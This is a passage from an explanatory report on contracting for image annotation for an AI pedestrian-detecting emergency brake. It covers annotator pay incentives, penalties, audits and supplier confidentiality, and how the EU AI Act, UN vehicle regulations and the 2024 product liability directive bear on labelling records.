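| Per box | Adding doubtful boxes and avoiding half-hidden people, who take longer than parked cars | Set a higher price for pedestrians and count false boxes |
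| Per action (draw, adjust or confirm) | Moving good pre-labels by a pixel, if adjusting pays more than confirming | Pay for adjustments only if the pre-label was outside the tolerance |
| Per hour | Working slowly | Compare the output with the pilot |

Even if the contract sets an hourly rate, the provider may pay its annotators per box or give them a daily quota, and either would give them a reason to rush. The Tier-1 should ask how annotators are paid and whether they have quotas.

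A penalty works only if avoiding errors costs the provider less than risking a rejection. Under the acceptance rule in the table, a delivery with 1 per cent wrong boxes fails about 35 per cent of the time, and one with 0.5 per cent about 7 per cent. If a rejection costs the provider €40,000 in rework, halving its error rate saves it an average of

(0.35 − 0.07) × €40,000 = €11,200.

An extra round of review that costs €20,000 would not be worth it to the provider. If a penalty doubled the cost of a rejection to €80,000, the saving from the review would rise to €22,400, which is more than the review costs.

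Higher penalties do not always help, because the provider can raise its price or put more effort into disputing errors. Everyone Heyn and colleagues interviewed agreed, from experience rather than measurement, that the cost of annotation rises exponentially with its quality but only linearly with its quantity. If they are right, the Tier-1 should pay for very strict limits only where it needs them, for example in the 10,000 test frames.

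Penalties can also discourage a provider from reporting its own errors. Suppose the provider notices at batch 60 that one team has misread a rule since batch 10. If it faces a penalty for every wrong label, it may say nothing and hope the problem doesn't appear in the customer's sample. The contract could waive the penalty for errors the provider reports itself, but still require it to correct them. For a first failure, retraining may achieve more than a fine. The perception expert quoted above said the company tracks performance in detail to find errors and retrain people on them.

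### What suppliers do not want to show

A safety engineer told Heyn and colleagues that customers normally see a supplier's development details only at joint reviews on the supplier's premises, because the details are intellectual property. An annotation provider's labelling models and checking software may be its main advantage over competitors. Privacy law limits what the provider may disclose about its staff. The provider also holds other customers' instructions, which could reveal what a rival's unreleased car can recognise.

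The Tier-1 can judge much of the labelling company's reliability without receiving its labelling model or its labellers' names. To test the model, the Tier-1 can send 500 frames with known answers, including many wheelchair users, and check the boxes that come back against those answers. To assess the labellers, it needs their test results, listed by code.

Other customers' rules matter because annotators can carry them over to the Tier-1's frames. Suppose 12 of the 60 annotators also work on a project whose definition of "pedestrian" excludes wheelchair users. The provider can tell the Tier-1 that the definitions differ without showing it that project's instructions, and either give the 12 people a further test or keep them off the Tier-1's frames.

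During a visit, the Tier-1's inspectors could choose ten delivered boxes, without telling the provider in advance which ones, and ask to trace each back to an annotator's code, a test result and a version of the instructions. They could read these records on the provider's screens without copying them. But they would learn little about annotators who work from home or in a subcontractor's office in another country.

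An independent auditor can see confidential material that the provider would not show a customer, then answer questions both sides have agreed on, such as whether everyone who labelled batches 41 to 50 had passed the test on version 1.4. If the provider alone chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, so the two companies should choose one together. They could also deposit a sealed copy of the records with a third party, who opens it if the provider goes bankrupt or a court needs the evidence.

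Heyn and colleagues recommend open-source tools for joint development because companies can share them more easily and see how they work. This would help with the tools but not with staff records or other customers' rules. A provider that keeps using its own tool can at least deliver labels and logs in a format other software can read.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches cars

The EU's 2024 AI Act has detailed rules on labelled data, but they do not apply directly to a car's emergency brake. The Act's strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components of products that need approval from an outside body. A brake that uses AI to recognise pedestrians seems to fit that description, but the Act treats some products, including cars, separately. Section B of its list of product laws, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, covers aviation and vehicles.

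*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. Under its wording, only the classification rule, a new article on road tests and similar trials, and the final provisions generally apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. The table shows how this affects the rules most relevant to labelling.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it bind the maker of the brake? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Suitable management of training and test data, including their labels | Not directly |
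| Annex IV | Technical documentation that describes the labelling procedures, where relevant | Not directly |
| Article 25(4) | A written agreement with suppliers on information, access and assistance | No |
| Articles 107 and 109 | Future EU vehicle rules must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account | No, they bind the European Commission |

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires datasets to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose, but sets no maximum error rate. The Commission's *Annex IV* page names labelling procedures without specifying how detailed their description must be.

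Article 25(4) comes closest to what the Tier-1 wants. It requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in writing the information and assistance that the developer needs to comply with the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that this covers any third party that supplies tools, services or components. *Recital 88* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions suppliers who help to train and test models. A labelling service would probably count. The July amendment allows "providers and operators" to be fined for breaching this duty. The Act uses "provider" for the developer of an AI system, so it is uncertain whether an annotation company could be fined.

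Future vehicle rules may include some of the EU AI Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 107* and *Article 109* pages show the changes to the two main EU regulations on vehicle approval and safety. When the Commission adopts certain further rules under those regulations, it has to consider the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10. These changes have applied since 27 July 2026. According to the amending regulation, corresponding requirements will be added to the vehicle laws "in due course", with no date given. Article 25, which covers agreements with suppliers, is in a different section of the Act, so future vehicle rules do not have to include a duty to make them.

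The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. No duty for the brake starts on either date, but the duties may still affect an annotation provider that also labels images for another kind of customer, such as a developer of safety systems for controlling road traffic, which is an Annex III use.

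A Tier-1 can ask now, with little effort, for a description of the labelling procedures that would also satisfy Annex IV. It could reasonably wait for the vehicle rules before asking for more records, but a car model stays on sale for years, and the annotators who can explain the labelling may soon leave. A researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that annotation requirements do not have to change later if the legal expectations are clear early on.

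### Vehicle approval

The vehicle maker must get approval for each type of car, and many of the technical rules come from the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars. Its track tests include a child-sized pedestrian dummy crossing the road, so a braking system could pass them even if its training labels left out wheelchair users. The regulation sets no rules for how the vehicle maker buys labels.

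UN Regulation No. 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, goes further by requiring the vehicle maker to have suitable arrangements with its suppliers, such as contracts, to ensure that they also manage safety properly. The regulation does not cover the invented brake. Where it applies, the vehicle maker has a reason to demand process records from a Tier-1, but the Tier-1 gains no right to demand them from an annotation company.

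### When the brake injures someone

Product liability law is a stronger reason to keep labelling records. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly covers software. It applies to products first put on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to put it into national law. A correction in May 2026 made the start a day earlier, because products first sold on 9 December would otherwise have fallen under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

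Suppose a car sold in 2028 hits a person in a wheelchair because the brake did not react. The injured person can claim compensation from the vehicle maker and from the Tier-1 that made the defective brake. A case could run as follows:

1. The injured person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a recording of the accident. In judging whether the brake was defective, the court also considers that it failed to do the one thing it was for.
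2. At the person's request, the court orders the companies to disclose relevant evidence that they have, for example test reports and labelling instructions. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If a company does not disclose this evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. Even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect if one is likely and the technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.
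5. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

Once a court presumes a defect, a company without records has little to rebut it with. That is a reason to keep records, even though a company has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal and some records, such as labelling instructions that define a pedestrian as someone on foot, would help the injured person. One interviewee, discussing the risk of litigation with Heyn and colleagues, said it was "not good enough to just believe what our supplier says".

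Which company is liable can also depend on the records. The Tier-1 supplier can avoid liability if it proves that the defect came from the vehicle maker's instructions, for example a written requirement to detect only people on foot. To prove this, it needs a record of who approved the definition.

The directive's disclosure rules apply between the injured person and the companies in court, so they do not let the Tier-1 demand anything from its annotation provider. If only the provider has the log of annotators' questions, the Tier-1 will usually need a contractual right to obtain it.

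That right has to last long after the annotation project closes, because a claim normally expires ten years after the car went on the market, or 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. If the last car with this brake goes on sale in 2035, claims could arrive until 2045. The Tier-1 should therefore collect the records with each batch instead of relying on the provider to keep them. It also needs the records for labels it buys later to retrain the detector, because a manufacturer remains responsible for defects in software updates under its control.

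The Tier-1 cannot reduce what it owes the injured person by blaming the annotators or pointing to a contract. After paying, it can seek money from other companies that are liable under the directive, but the annotation provider is probably not one of them. The directive makes component manufacturers liable, and a component has to be integrated into the product or connected to it. Labels train the detector but do not go into the car. The directive does not mention training labels, so courts may have to settle the question.

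Until they do, the Tier-1 needs a clause making the provider share the cost of damage that its errors cause. A provider may accept this only up to a limit, such as the €300,000 price of the job. With that limit, if a court awarded €2 million and the provider's annotators were entirely at fault, the Tier-1, the vehicle maker and their insurers would still have to pay at least €1.7 million.
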